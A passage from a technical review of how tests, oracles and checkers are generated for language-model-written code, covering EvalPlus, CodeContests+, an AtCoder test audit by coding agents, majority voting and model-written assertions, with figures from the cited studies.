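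Much the same seems to hold for QuixBugs. For *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018) prepared a Java version with 259 tests and found that each of the 40 buggy programs fails at least one. Jin and Chen, however, used the Python version.

GPT-4o's filtered results on HumanEval look less impressive next to the perfect score from the tests alone, because GPT-4o still rejected 38 correct programs. All 38 pass the benchmark's tests, so the most likely explanations are that GPT-4o supplied no usable fix or that the program failed one of its extra tests.

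Those extra tests probably contained mistakes. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) checked tests that GPT-4o wrote for the same benchmarks and found that about 90% of the expected outputs were right on HumanEval and 86% on MBPP. At 90% accuracy, if errors are independent, a suite of five tests has about a 41% chance of containing at least one wrong expected output.

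The three buggy programs that the filter admitted are harder to explain. Jin and Chen suggest that some buggy programs pass because the tests are limited, especially on QuixBugs. But every buggy HumanEval function fails at least one of the benchmark's tests, so it should never count as passing. These programs could have got through in the extra rounds of judging, where the model gives a new verdict, or the results may have varied between runs. The number of programs in each of the four cases would help settle this, but Jin and Chen don't report it.

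The way the buggy programs were chosen also hides the filter's main weakness. The filter goes wrong when a bug escapes the tests, but a bug that escapes HumanEval's tests would not qualify for the collection. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) built a similar collection by flipping operators in correct HumanEval solutions and checking whether each altered program failed a test. In early trials, five still passed, either because they were still correct or because the tests were too weak to expose the error. GPT-4o's 1.8% is therefore a poor guide to how often the filter would admit wrong code elsewhere.

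Some of the MBPP code labeled faulty may be correct. Jin and Chen don't name the collection that supplied the faulty openings of the MBPP functions. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Joint Rewriting and Completion of Code* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to make such openings, which is to alter correct programs automatically, for example by changing an operator or removing a condition, and then cut each program off at some point after the change. These edits don't always create a bug. In the correct duplicate counter, replacing `> 1` with `!= 1` makes no difference, because every value being counted occurs at least once. If Jin and Chen's MBPP set contains harmless edits like this, some of the apparent false acceptances are correct.

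Jin and Chen don't report running the filter on generated tests alone, so their results don't show how it performs without trusted tests. The nearest evidence comes from Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*. They had Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b write solutions to 64 HumanEval tasks, each with at least three tests. They kept the programs that passed their own tests, then used a larger independent suite to check whether those programs were correct.

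Of the 370 programs kept, 24 failed the independent suite. The published counts imply that only about 55 of the 512 attempts failed that suite, so roughly 44% of the failing programs passed the models' own tests. The screen also discarded 111 programs that the independent suite passed. Some were discarded because the tests imported the solution from a separate file that didn't exist, not because the expected outputs were wrong. When Usami and colleagues supplied the missing module, the number fell to 77.

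The 44% figure doesn't predict how well the filter works. Each model wrote the tests together with its own program, so one misunderstanding could make both wrong, and the mistakes were the models' own rather than planted. But the gap between 44% and 1.8% is reason to suspect that the benchmark tests accounted for much of the filter's success.

### A successful repair can still be wrong

If the original code fails the generated tests and the proposed fix passes them, the filter keeps the model's "no" verdict. This result is good evidence that the original is wrong but much weaker evidence that the fix is correct, since the fix is so far only a plausible patch.

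If the only tests were [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 1], for example, the filter would record the earlier capping patch for the duplicate counter as a successful repair even though the patch is wrong. The verdict on the original code would still be right.

QuixBugs has many patches like that. Ye and colleagues ran five repair tools on the Java programs and obtained 64 plausible patches for 15 of them. Of these, 33 were wrong, including every patch for 8 of the programs. Newly generated tests, with the corrected program as the oracle, exposed 32 of the wrong patches, and a person had to find the last one. The tools predate language models that write code, and 14 of the 33 wrong patches were for the same program, so the proportion is weak evidence about fixes from a model like GPT-4o. But the results show that tests that expose every original bug can still miss a bad repair. A team that applies fixes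 automatically would have to check them separately.

### Limits and possible improvements

Jin and Chen acknowledge that the filter is only as good as its tests, and that relying on GPT-4o for all the extra ones is risky. If those tests regularly miss some kind of input, the filter will treat programs as equivalent when they aren't, and if they include made-up constraints, the filter will be too strict. The experiments cover short, self-contained Python functions. Real projects have hidden dependencies and requirements such as security, which a handful of input-output tests may not cover.

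Their suggestions include having several models write the tests, looking for agreement among several oracles, and adding static checks, which analyze code without running it. They also propose metamorphic relations, which are rules about how changing the input should affect the output. For the duplicate counter, one rule is that adding another copy of a value that already occurs twice must not change the answer. The wrong program returns 1 on [1, 1] and 2 on [1, 1, 1], which breaks the rule, and we can see this without working out the right answer for either list.

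Another suggestion is property-based testing, which checks a general condition on many generated inputs. For example, the number of repeated values can never exceed half the length of the list, because each takes up at least two places. The wrong program breaks this condition on [1, 1, 1] as well, but the test detects this only if the generator produces such a list.

The filter could also use the two programs to guide the search for inputs. *DiffTestGen* (2026) presents a tool that prompts a model for tests aimed at the changed part of a program, and repeats this until the tests have run all the changed code or new tests stop reaching more of it. That would not be enough for the duplicate counter, because its changed line runs on every list, even if no value occurs three times. The search would have to look for inputs on which the two programs give different outputs.

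Better tests would reduce the number of wrong programs that the filter lets through after the model rejects them. They would not help with wrong programs that the model accepts unless the filter also tested accepted programs, which it could do without a proposed fix.

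## Generating additional test inputs

A suite that misses a bug needs more inputs, and each new input needs a correct output to compare against. For short functions and programming-contest problems, someone has usually already written a program that solves the task. Running that program on any input gives the expected output, so a language model only has to supply the inputs.

### EvalPlus

Liu and colleagues set the pattern for later work in 2023 with EvalPlus, a system they used to enlarge HumanEval. It has four steps:

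1. Show ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing inputs, and ask for interesting new ones. This gives about 30 starting inputs, called seeds, per problem.
2. Pick an input at random, change it slightly, and add the result to the pool if the task allows it. Repeat, aiming for 1,000 new inputs within an hour.
3. Run the program under test and the reference solution on every input. Any difference in output counts as a failure.
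4. If the suite takes too long to run, keep only the most useful inputs.

Liu and colleagues call the second step type-aware mutation because the change depends on the type of data. The step raises or lowers an integer by 1 and removes or repeats part of a string. In a list, it can remove an item, repeat one, or replace one with a mutated copy.

If the seed for the duplicate counter is [1, 1, 2], mutating the last item to 1 gives [1, 1, 1], which exposes the wrong counter. Repeating a randomly chosen item exposes the bug two times out of three, because two of the three items are 1s and repeating either gives three 1s. Mutation does much better than the random five-number lists did because the seed already contains a repeated value. Starting from [1, 2, 3], mutation would need at least two changes to expose the bug.

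The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original by Liu and colleagues' count. GPT-4 wrote one program for each of the 164 problems, and its score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on HumanEval+, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed were wrong. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on HumanEval+.

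Most of those tests were redundant. The reduction step looks for a small set of tests that still runs the same branches of the code and catches the same deliberately altered programs and the same wrong programs by other models. It left 16.1 tests per problem. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them, so they caught 17 of the 20 wrong programs. But choosing them required running the full suite first.

The comparison also revealed defects in 18 of HumanEval's original reference solutions, 11% of the total. One was supposed to check dates, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject December 31, 1999. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

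HumanEval+ and its counterpart MBPP+ are now standard benchmarks. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) reports a new model's scores on both. It also reports results on a harder benchmark, because strong models already score close to the maximum on HumanEval and MBPP. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) uses 180 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to study whether showing a model some tests helps it write better code.

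Generated suites also help train models. In reinforcement learning, a model can earn a reward whenever its program passes all the tests, so it is rewarded for mistakes if wrong code passes. Much of this training uses contest problems, where bad inputs are a serious difficulty.

### Inputs that the task does not allow

Contest problems restrict their inputs. A typical problem lists jobs, some of which depend on others, and asks for an order in which to do them. It guarantees that the dependencies contain no cycle. If a test includes a cycle anyway, no valid order exists, and even a correct program may crash or print nonsense. Failing such a test therefore doesn't show that a program is wrong.

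Mutation easily breaks such guarantees, since adding a single dependency can create a cycle. CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems, used mutation to generate its additional tests. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 67.1% of these 1.18 million tests were legal. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of correct solutions. The two main reasons were illegal inputs and tests that accepted only one answer to problems that have several.

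Liu and colleagues wrote the input rules for 83 HumanEval problems by hand, as assertions. That is impractical for thousands of contest problems, so Wang and colleagues had a language model write a validator for each one. A validator is a program that reads an input and reports any constraint it violates. Their system uses two model agents, both given the problem statement. One writes a program that generates inputs, plus about 20 commands that run it at different sizes and on special cases. The other writes the validator. When an input fails validation, the first agent receives the reason and revises its generator. A generator can also produce very large inputs, such as a graph with a million points, which a model could not type out.

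Validators can also be wrong. Running one on the sample inputs in the problem statement shows whether it rejects legal inputs. It doesn't reveal a forgotten constraint, because a validator that accepts everything also accepts the samples. Wang and colleagues had no automatic check for forgotten constraints. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) addresses the problem by prompting the model to pay close attention to phrases like "It's guaranteed that". *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) describes a second screen, which discards any input on which more than 5% of the known correct solutions disagree. Some errors still get through, and *CodeHacker* (2026) gives corrected validators for two problems in CodeContests+.

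The smallest version of CodeContests+ has about a quarter as many tests per problem as CodeContests, but its tests reliably separated correct submissions from wrong ones on over 80% more problems. The benefit for training was smaller. On a separate benchmark, a model trained on the best problems in CodeContests+ solved 81.2% of medium problems and 34.0% of hard ones, while a model trained on the original collection solved 78.6% and 32.9%. Part of that gain may come from the selection of problems rather than the better tests.

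A valid test input can still fail to expose a bug. In *VIBEPASS* (2026), twelve models had to write a test that exposed the bug in a program they were told was faulty. On average, they wrote a valid input 86.4% of the time but exposed the bug only 61.3% of the time.

### Auditing the tests of a contest site

Contest sites judge submissions with hidden test suites, and many datasets treat a submission that passed as correct. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong programs among submissions to AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They took the first 200 accepted C++ submissions for each of 106 problems, or all of them if there were fewer, which gave 20,375 programs.

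Five coding agents then wrote up to 50 inputs per problem. Each agent saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, not the official tests or the programs under audit. The agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, Google's Antigravity running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two open-source agents, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, both running DeepSeek V4 Pro.

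To get expected outputs, Xie and colleagues ran eight accepted solutions to each problem and took the majority answer. They flagged every submission that gave a different answer or crashed. A flag is only a disagreement, however, and it took several more steps to establish that a program was wrong. For Codex, the numbers went as follows:

| Step | Submissions left |
|---|---|
| Flagged with Codex's inputs and not shown wrong by the official tests | 746 |
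| Remove 10 that the official tests catch for being too slow | 736 |
| Remove 7 whose failure did not recur reliably | 729 |
| Remove 125 for which the eight reference solutions were the outlier | 604 |
| Remove 15 that differed only by floating-point rounding | 589 |
| Remove any that failed only on illegal inputs (none) | 589 |

Even a careful oracle can be wrong, because eight accepted solutions can share a mistake. Xie and colleagues therefore had a sample of 80 accepted submissions vote on each disputed answer. In 125 cases the vote favored the flagged program, so they withdrew those flags. All but two came from a single problem, and for that problem a vote of all 200 sampled submissions gave the same result. Without this check, about one in six of the 729 reproducible flags would have been false.

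A model wrote the validators for the legality check from the problem statement alone. Each validator had to accept every official input and reject an empty one. Xie and colleagues also tested a sample of the validators on 416 deliberately illegal inputs, including trees with a cycle and permutations with a repeated number. The validators rejected all of them.

Some of the surviving bugs are very simple. One program that looks for repeats within a string returns 0 for "aa" instead of 1, because it never records a match found in the first row of its table. Newly written solvers later recomputed the expected answers behind the wrong-answer findings, and no result contradicted them. The other 44 of the 589 were crashes, which Xie and colleagues traced to a cause in the code.

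Codex showed that 2.9% of the accepted submissions were wrong. The other agents each found between 514 and 597 wrong programs, and the five together found 906, or 4.4%. One of the authors checked 203 of these by hand and overturned none. Both percentages are minimums for this sample, because a program that passed on all the agents' inputs may still be wrong. They are not estimates for AtCoder as a whole, since the sample covers only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems.

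For the five agents together, checking that inputs were legal mattered more than any other check. Xie and colleagues dropped 1,094 submissions because every input that made them fail was illegal. Without validators, the number of submissions reported as wrong would have more than doubled. Illegal inputs made up less than 4% of what any agent wrote, but a single one can make many correct programs look wrong because every submission to the problem runs on it. Some of the 1,094 may be wrong, but nobody went back to look for legal inputs that would prove it.

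### What the official tests still catch

The official suites remain useful despite the agents' success. Xie and colleagues also ran 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected. The official tests caught 93.6% of them, and the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. These figures count only wrong answers and crashes as failures, and most of the programs that the official suites seem to miss actually run too long on the official inputs.

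Among the rejected submissions, the official tests caught 1,136 programs that Codex's inputs missed. Among the accepted ones, Codex's inputs caught 589 that the official tests missed. These counts aren't directly comparable, because AtCoder's tests had already rejected every program in the first group and passed every program in the second. The first group therefore favors the official tests, and the second favors Codex. Xie and colleagues conclude that the official suite is still the stronger test if only one is available, and that agents are best used to find what it misses.

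### Agent-written and random inputs

Random inputs, also limited to 50 per problem, caught 82.7% of the rejected AtCoder submissions, about 9 to 10 percentage points fewer than any agent's inputs. This is still high for such a simple method, and it suggests that most wrong contest programs are not very hard to expose.

The gap was much wider on wrong programs that passed the public sample tests. Xie and colleagues collected 41 problems that Codeforces, another contest site, published between March and June 2026, after the training cutoff of the model that wrote the inputs. Language models wrote solutions to these problems, and 63 of the solutions passed the sample tests but failed on a legal input from at least one of the compared methods. The table shows the share of the 63 that each method catches with a given number of inputs.

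| Source of inputs | 1 input | 5 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (Claude Code) | 22.3% | 57.0% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| CodeContests+ method | 20.5% | 53.1% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
| EvalPlus-style mutation | 12.3% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 71.1% |
| CodeContests mutation | 7.5% | 24.6% | 40.3% | 50.5% |
| Random generator | 17.5% | 26.5% | 37.7% | 45.3% |

The 95.2% is a share of the bugs that at least one method found, so the true rate may be lower. The sample is also small, and the agent's lead over the CodeContests+ method is statistically clear at 50 inputs but not at 20. EvalPlus was at a disadvantage because contest inputs are plain text, so Xie and colleagues' version of it had to guess which parts were numbers and which were words.

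The methods also differed in effort, even when they produced the same number of inputs. The agent worked for several minutes on a typical problem, running its inputs and revising them. To measure the effect, Xie and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro generate inputs for 19 of the problems, with and without an agent around it. With 50 inputs, the agent caught 90.3% of the wrong programs, and a single request to the model caught 66.5%. Taking the 50 inputs from four separate requests caught 79.0%, so about half of the agent's advantage could come from making more attempts.

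Random inputs fall behind agent-written ones because later random inputs mostly catch wrong programs that earlier ones already caught. On a further 24 Codeforces problems, the first random input caught 65% as many wrong programs as 20 random inputs, while the first agent-written input caught 32% as many as 20 agent-written inputs. From the sixth input on, each additional agent-written input caught another 2.6% of the wrong programs on average, compared with 0.4% for each random input.

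Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, saw the same leveling off and proposed a formula for it. If a single test catches a wrong program with probability *p*, and the tests have an average correlation *ρ*, the share caught approaches roughly

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*)

as the number of tests grows. With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.2, unlimited tests are worth only five independent ones and catch about 67% of wrong programs. The formula is a rough description, not a law. Independent random inputs will eventually expose any bug that they have some chance of hitting, but when that chance is 1 in 100,000, as with the five-number lists, "eventually" is no help to a tester.

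Adding more mutated inputs also brings diminishing returns. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) applied EvalPlus's mutations to MBPP and looked for inputs on which GPT-4o's solutions to the same task disagreed. This exposed errors in 68.1% of the faulty tasks with 100 inputs and in 74.5% with 10,000. More inputs can't expose some of the remaining errors, because solutions that share a mistake never disagree about it.

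### When one model writes both the code and the inputs

A model that misses a case when writing a program may miss it again when writing test inputs. Valentin and colleagues worried that EvalPlus could therefore make a model's code look more correct than it is if the model wrote its own seed inputs, so they used the benchmarks' inputs as seeds instead.

Ma and colleagues found some support for the worry. They took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that relies partly on generated inputs, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. Models also passed their own tests more often than official ones. Generated tests were worst at catching errors in programs written by people, whose mistakes were more varied than the models'. But these results come from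 models of 2024 and early 2025 that wrote tests without an agent. The agents in the AtCoder audit caught over 90% of wrong human submissions.

A more direct test gives less reason to worry that a model's inputs will miss its own mistakes. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied short programs that needed repair after an upgrade to Python, Node.js or SQLite. The correct outputs came from running the old program on the old software. Four models wrote inputs and chose repairs, and the researchers tried each model's inputs on every model's repairs. A model's inputs were no worse at catching its own wrong repairs than at catching another model's. The ability of the model that wrote the inputs seemed to matter more, and GPT-5.6-luna's inputs worked best. This comparison covered only 21 tasks, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

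In the same experiment, typical inputs let through 41.0% of all possible wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, which the researchers wrote from the release notes, reduced this to 6.5%. Adding up to three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna instead reduced it to 7.0%. The release notes showed where to look, which is a large advantage over having only a description of the task.

Using several models should help if they overlook different things. In the AtCoder audit, even the most successful agent missed about a third of the 906 wrong programs that the five agents exposed together. But a second run of the same agent might also have exposed more, as the experiment with four requests suggests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes the benefit of mixing model families as an open question. Different models can also overlook the same kinds of input. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*,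 Shi and Luo (2026) examined 14,320 tests by four models and found that the tests concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual values and error cases.

Showing a model the faulty code before it writes tests does more damage, apparently to the expected outputs rather than the inputs. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write complete tests, including the expected outputs, for faulty programs that were fairly hard to catch. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the request for tests came in the same conversation as the faulty program. Yet the tests written from the description were often the least likely to use an input on which the faulty program and the reference solution differ. The models that had seen the code apparently chose useful inputs but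 wrote the wrong expected outputs for them.

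## Deciding what the correct output is

Running code on a test input reveals a wrong output only if the tester can tell that it is wrong. The wrong duplicate counter returns 2 on [1, 1, 1], and a tester who doesn't know that the answer should be 1 has no reason to object. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how many faults escape this way. They say a test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program give a different output from a correct one, and detects the fault if the oracle also flags that output. They collected 6,066 wrong programs written by five language models and had a model write tests for them. The suites triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults on average, but detected only 1% to 2%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers kept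 only hard faults, which at most a quarter of the available tests triggered. The gap between the two rates comes from the expected outputs, not from this selection.

### A program that already works

The most convenient way to get the correct output is to run a reference solution. Benchmark problems come with one, and when someone wants to rewrite or speed up working code, the original can serve as one. New code usually has no reference solution.

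A reference solution can be wrong, as 11% of HumanEval's original ones were. It also gives an answer where the description gives none, and a test can then wrongly require that answer. In a pilot for *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), an agent's program failed the enlarged tests for one MBPP task because they used a negative number, which the description doesn't cover. In the paper's main experiment, some tests required a service to accept passwords made of characters that can't be encoded. The tests looked valid because the specification left this open and the reference happened to accept such passwords. They blocked correct programs in 2 of 15 runs. The developers' own patches, which serve as references for real projects, can have the same defect.

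### Letting several programs vote

Without a reference solution, a tester can have a model write many programs for the same task, run them all on an input and take the most common output as correct. This works as long as the programs make different mistakes. If ten programs are meant to count duplicates but six count surplus copies instead, the most common output on [1, 1, 1] is 2, and the four correct programs fail the test. In the AtCoder audit, a larger sample of programs sometimes outvoted eight that a contest site had accepted.

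The size of the majority suggests how far to trust it. In *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) accept the vote if at least 80% of the programs agree. Otherwise, they have the model write new programs for that exact input and take the vote among those instead.

One MBPP task is to compute the Eulerian number *a*(*n*, *m*), the number of ways to order *n* different numbers so that exactly *m* of them are followed by a larger one. For *n* = 0 and *m* = 10 the answer is 0, but the most common output of the general programs was 1. The programs written for that input included a special case for *n* = 0 and got it right, although they were wrong in general. When the task was to divide 10 by −2, the general programs all divided correctly, but the program written for that input added a needless minus sign.

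The method gives a modest improvement. Lee and colleagues used the resulting tests to rank five candidate solutions per task, with Llama 3.1 8B writing both the solutions and the tests. The tests ranked a correct candidate first in 62.5% of HumanEval tasks and 61.6% of MBPP tasks, compared with 59.8% on both for a plain majority vote. Ranking also makes wrong expected outputs less harmful. A candidate's score is the share of tests it passes, so one bad test lowers a correct program's score instead of eliminating the program.

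### Disagreement as a warning

The programs can be useful even if nobody trusts the vote. If two of them give different outputs on the same input, at least one is wrong, and it takes no oracle to see that. Valentin and colleagues turned this observation into a bound. Let *E* be the probability that a program sampled from a model gives the wrong output on a random input, and let *D* be the probability that two such programs give different outputs. A disagreement requires at least one of the two to be wrong, and the chance of that is at most *E* + *E*. Therefore

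*D* ≤ 2*E*, or *E* ≥ *D*/2.

The bound can be far below the true error. Across 16 models, programs for the same MBPP task disagreed 12% of the time on average, so the error had to be at least 6%. The actual error was 30%.

Disagreement works better as a warning that something is wrong with a task. With ten programs per task, it appeared in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which the programs made any error. For GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement revealed 40% of the faulty tasks with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty, while the cost rose from about $2 to $44. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, from 0.2 to 1 increased the detection rate from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost.

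When all the programs share an error, comparing their outputs misses it because they don't disagree. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval. Some of MBPP's 19% may come from its vague descriptions.

Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms and prove that none can occur, assuming each input has exactly one correct output. When a task accepts several answers, two correct programs can give different outputs. When a program and a model's proposed fix give different outputs, the difference also doesn't show which output is right, so someone still has to decide.

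### Assertions written by a model

Usually, a language model decides what the correct output is and writes it into the test. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this with asking a model for a verdict. To give a verdict, the model saw a HumanEval task and one program and said whether the program was correct. To write tests, it saw only the task and produced a test suite, which the researchers ran on the same programs. Qwen2.5 models wrote all 2,464 programs, of which 1,560 passed the EvalPlus tests and 904 failed.

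The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of programs passed by a check that are correct with the share of correct programs that the check passes.

| Model size (parameters) | F1 of verdicts | F1 of suites | Correct programs the suites passed | Wrong programs the suites failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
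| 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 33% | 94% |
| 7 billion | 0.85 | 0.31 | 19% | 98% |
| 14 billion | 0.74 | 0.44 | 29% | 97% |
| 72 billion | 0.90 | 0.59 | 42% | 97% |

The F1 scores overstate how good the verdicts are. Because 63% of the programs are correct, a judge that approved everything would score 0.78, and two of the four models scored lower. The suites fail whichever score is used, since even the best model's suites rejected 58% of the correct programs. The last column is weak evidence that the suites work, because a suite that rejects nearly every program will also reject nearly all the wrong ones.

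Most of the bad suites contained wrong expected outputs rather than broken code. In a separate run with the 14-billion-parameter model, 115 of 164 suites (70%) ran normally but failed the reference solution on an assertion, while 15 crashed. A single wrong assertion makes a suite reject correct code, so a model that is fairly good at working out individual outputs can still get most of its suites wrong.

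Each model had to write its test suite in one attempt, without reasoning first or running anything. With the best of four prompt wordings, the 14-billion-parameter model's suites passed 51% of correct programs, up from 29%. Stronger models did not do much better under the same conditions, with 36% for GPT-5.1 and 44% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues then let those two models reason first, at a low effort setting, on 80 of the tasks. Opus went from passing 49% of correct programs to passing 79%. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 32%, a drop small enough to be chance. Reasoning can help, but a trial with two models doesn't show when it will.

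In another of their experiments, they gave models a list of 15 words and an exact rule, such as "contains a double letter". When the models had to list the matching words, they scored between 0.26 and 0.48. When they had to write the rule as a Python function, all three model sizes tested scored at least 0.98. So the models can write a nearly perfect check when given the exact rule. This suggests that the difficulty in a programming task lies in working out the rule from prose and a few examples.

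### Rescuing a suite with one correct program

A test suite that fails a program known to be correct must contain a bad test. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded every suite that failed the reference solution. This reduced the share of other correct programs that the suites rejected from 58–92% to at most 5%, but it left only 20% to 39% of the suites written by Qwen models and 5% of those written by Mistral 7B. A quarter of the remaining Mistral suites were useless because they passed every program.

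Most of the discarded suites became usable once the researchers corrected their expected values. They ran the reference solution on each input and replaced any wrong expected value with its output, without deleting any assertions. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. For Mistral, which started with the fewest usable suites, the number rose more than tenfold. They then tried the repaired Qwen suites on programs that hadn't been used in the repair. The suites rejected 3.6% of the correct programs and 94.6% of the wrong ones.

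This is good evidence that the model chose useful inputs but miscalculated the expected outputs. If the inputs had been poor, correcting the outputs would have produced test suites that almost any code would pass.

Replacing values did not fix every Qwen suite. Each one that still failed required an error on some input that the task description never mentions. Jin and Chen found the same problem in verdicts, with 14% of wrong rejections based on an added requirement.

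The low rejection rates also depend on which models wrote the programs being tested. Qwen models wrote the correct programs and many of the suites. On correct programs by three other model families, the rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4% for the filtered Qwen suites and from 5.9% to 16.1% for Mistral's repaired suites. Some of the tests evidently depended on details that one family's programs tend to share.

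Both methods need a correct program, so neither can provide an oracle if one doesn't already exist. A repaired suite is much like an EvalPlus suite, with inputs from a model and outputs from a reference solution.

### Checkers written by coding agents

A coding agent can explore a project, run its draft tests and revise them, which the models in that study could not do. Two later studies had agents write checkers, programs that pass or fail any attempt at a task. The checkers still erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

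*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models could write checkers for 222 tasks. Some tasks were code changes from SWE-bench Verified, and others involved calling software tools or carrying out requests in simulated apps and customer-service systems. The models never saw the 4,993 attempts their checkers would judge, which included several valid ways of doing most tasks. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted between 21% and 70% of the valid attempts and rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67% of the valid attempts and rejecting 95% of the invalid ones. On the code changes, the checkers accepted 40% of the valid attempts, averaged across models.

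A minority of checkers produced most of the false rejections. For the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every attempt at a task, right or wrong. Running a checker on one known-correct attempt would reveal this fault, just as running the reference solution revealed bad test suites.

The agents could have written a correct attempt themselves, and often tried. Yin and colleagues read the records behind 16 faulty checkers by Astra to find out why that hadn't helped. In eight cases, the agent never got a complete correct attempt to pass and submitted the checker anyway. In the other eight, the agent's trial attempts happened to satisfy the checker's unjustified condition. One checker for a Django task rejected patches that changed certain source files. The agent had tried it only on a patch to `query.py`, which the checker allowed,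 so it never discovered that a valid patch to an `__init__.py` file would fail. More trials with patches to allowed files would not have revealed the mistake.

The second study, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), presents a system that makes agents better at this job. The system tells the agent what evidence the checker will have, lets it look up rules that a task leaves unstated, and gives it nine short principles. Two of these are to judge results instead of implementation details and to make each check as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong. On all four benchmarks that score by execution, its checkers agreed with the official ones more often than checkers written by seven general-purpose agents using the same model. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

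Much of the improvement depended on the principles. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. On a customer-service benchmark, removing the principles lowered agreement from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same agent scored with no help. Without the principles, the agent used the extra information to write more assertions, which rejected more correct attempts.

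The official checkers tended to err in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong work, so a generated checker that was rightly stricter would count as mistaken in this comparison. However, the researchers removed the official errors they found, and it is hard to explain the rejection of a reference solution as justified strictness. The two studies share three authors, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

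### When almost every test is right

Sion and April found far fewer mistakes. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small Python services, each from a specification with ten requirements. A separate copy of Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-5.5 then tested the result. Depending on the setup, 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests were wrong, meaning that the reference implementation failed them because of what the tests required.

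That figure counts individual tests, while the earlier ones count rejected programs, and the two can be far apart. If 0.7% of tests are wrong and a suite has 100 of them, there is about an even chance that at least one is wrong. In the setup with the 0.7% rate, the tests as written would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. (The original count was 14. The other 6 blocks came from a bug in the researchers' software, which could not run one common kind of test.)

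The rate of wrong tests doesn't determine how many programs get blocked. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate, 2.3%, and blocked none of the 15. Most of the wrong tests required behavior that the specification leaves open, so a correct program could pass them by luck, or because Sonnet changed the program after seeing it fail.

The setting still explains much of the improvement. The specifications were precise, and the researchers had revised one of them to spell out subtle interactions. The model was also much newer than Qwen2.5, and it could reason. Sion and April checked the tests mainly against one reference implementation per service, so a test that depends on incidental behavior of that implementation would count as valid. Chen and colleagues instead ran each suite on many different correct programs.

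### Tests that record a fault as correct

A model that writes tests for existing code can get its expected outputs by running the code. For the buggy duplicate counter, this produces the assertion that [1, 1, 1] gives 2, which passes until someone fixes the bug.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied how often this happens in real projects. Regression tests record what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change breaks it. The researchers took 145 past changes to three large Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and put small faults into the changed code. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but at least one model-written test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, revising it up to six times until the test passed and ran the changed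 lines.

The researchers ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| Faulty code | Correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Is invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

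Tests that enforced a fault were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one. In SciPy, one fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should.

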